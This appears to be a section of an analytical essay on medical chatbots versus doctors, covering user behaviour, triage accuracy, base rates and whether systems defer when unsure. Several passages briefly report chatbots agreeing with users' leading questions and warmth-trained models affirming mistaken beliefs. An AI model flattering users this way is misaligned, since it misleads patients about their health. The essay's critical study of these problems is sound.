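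A chatbot's design can also change how users behave. In the first interviews by Sayres and colleagues, nine of ten people answered at least one question from a chatbot that gave its answer first, and all ten did so when the chatbot held its answer back. Later participants who ignored questions scattered through long replies said they didn't always notice the questions or think they mattered, which a transcript wouldn't show. Users' wording can also affect the chatbot. *What's Up, Doc?*, the analysis of real health conversations, finds leading questions that can push a chatbot into agreeing with the user. A chatbot could reduce this by asking an open question before it responds to the user's theory.

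Training users is an alternative to redesigning the chatbot. The Oxford participants got instructions for the task but no lessons in consulting a chatbot, so the study can't show what training would do. The chain suggests that teaching people to describe their symptoms perfectly would bring them only to about 48%, so a course would also have to teach them to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The nearest evidence on training comes from the Kenyan clinics that used AI Consult, where clinicians left far fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching and feedback.

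Persuading people to follow advice also makes them follow bad advice. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a separate safety study of decision support in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 7.8% of encounters included a harmful recommendation. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, although a follow-up found no patient harmed by it. They also cite work in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief. A friendlier chatbot might therefore get more people to follow its advice while making that advice worse.

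### Whether doctors decline too

Doctors also do worse with less information. In the Boston emergency-department experiment, where two doctors and o1 read the same records, the doctors' accuracy was 24 and 20 points lower at triage than at admission, and the model's was about 15 points lower. Some of the difference between triage and admission comes from the clues in the later records.

Breda and colleagues tested doctors on the Fitbit conversations. Two of three family doctors read each conversation with the chatbot's diagnoses removed and listed five possibilities, and the third marked all the lists without knowing who had written them. The odds that a list included the reported diagnosis were 2.56 times as high for the chatbot as for the doctors. The chatbot and the doctors did about equally well when the doctors felt confident, but the chatbot did significantly better when they felt neutral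 or unsure.

The comparison favours the chatbot in several ways. The doctors couldn't ask questions, as they normally would when unsure, and they weren't allowed to use search engines. Sorting the conversations by the doctors' doubts also picks out the cases that doctors find hard, including some that a chatbot might find easy. The researchers had also already dropped conversations with too little information for any diagnosis. Still, the chatbot also led on conversations that the doctors rated as complete, so missing facts can't explain its whole lead.

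Judging urgency gives the opposite result. In the triage conversations of Srirag and colleagues, emergency clinicians did far better than any model. This supports Ranji's view that clinicians are still better than models at real-world triage, although the conversations were simulated. It also matches the Oxford figures, where models named conditions well but chose dispositions poorly. A sparse account seems to reduce doctors' accuracy more than models' when they name a common illness, but less when they judge how urgent it is.

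None of these comparisons let doctors and chatbots each interview real patients. The comparison of AMIE with primary-care doctors used actors.

### What general-purpose training changes

A language model is trained on text about almost every disease and can reply to any message, so it may be less brittle than narrow automation. Breda and colleagues make a similar claim, describing their system as robust to the things that make doctors less accurate. They think its results point to reasoning "beyond mere pattern matching". They also tested it on 1,509 people from a general survey panel with a very different mix of illnesses. Its top-5 accuracy in this group was 72.6%, modestly lower than the 77.7% among Fitbit users.

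But they also suggest another explanation, that the model may have learned which illnesses are most common and may name the likeliest ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 of 100 people with a cough have a cold or another common infection, and 10 have something else. A system that always listed common infections would score 90% with or without the patients' histories, but it would miss all 10 of the others. Accuracy that holds up as information is removed is therefore reassuring only if it also holds up for uncommon and dangerous illnesses, and 517 everyday cases can't show much about those.

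David Woods distinguishes robustness from graceful extensibility, which here would mean asking for more information, deferring or referring the patient when a case is too hard. Steady average accuracy is evidence only of robustness, and general-purpose models have improved much more in robustness than in graceful extensibility. They now match doctors on some questions designed to mislead them, but in CARE-Bench they still usually failed to ask for more information when they needed it.

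Narrower systems sometimes handle this better because their designers built in a limit. K Health's program, for example, withheld its usual advice when it had low confidence about whether a patient needed the emergency department. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an autonomous primary-care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters that passed a confidence threshold, and in 87.0% of those that didn't. They cite the study as one that leaves out the hard cases, which is a fair criticism of the 96.3% figure, but it also shows that a system can identify some of its weaker answers and pass those patients to a clinician.

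Language models can have such limits too, but a model doesn't get them just by being general-purpose. A general-purpose chatbot with no threshold answers the woman with the suitcase as fluently as it answers someone with a cold, so she can't tell that its advice is less reliable for her. Sivanathan and colleagues propose testing for this by deliberately withholding parts of the history and scoring whether the system asks questions, defers or escalates, with a penalty for sending everyone to hospital. Running the same test on doctors, and letting them ask questions too, would show how much of the decline comes from the model and how much from the difficulty of the case.
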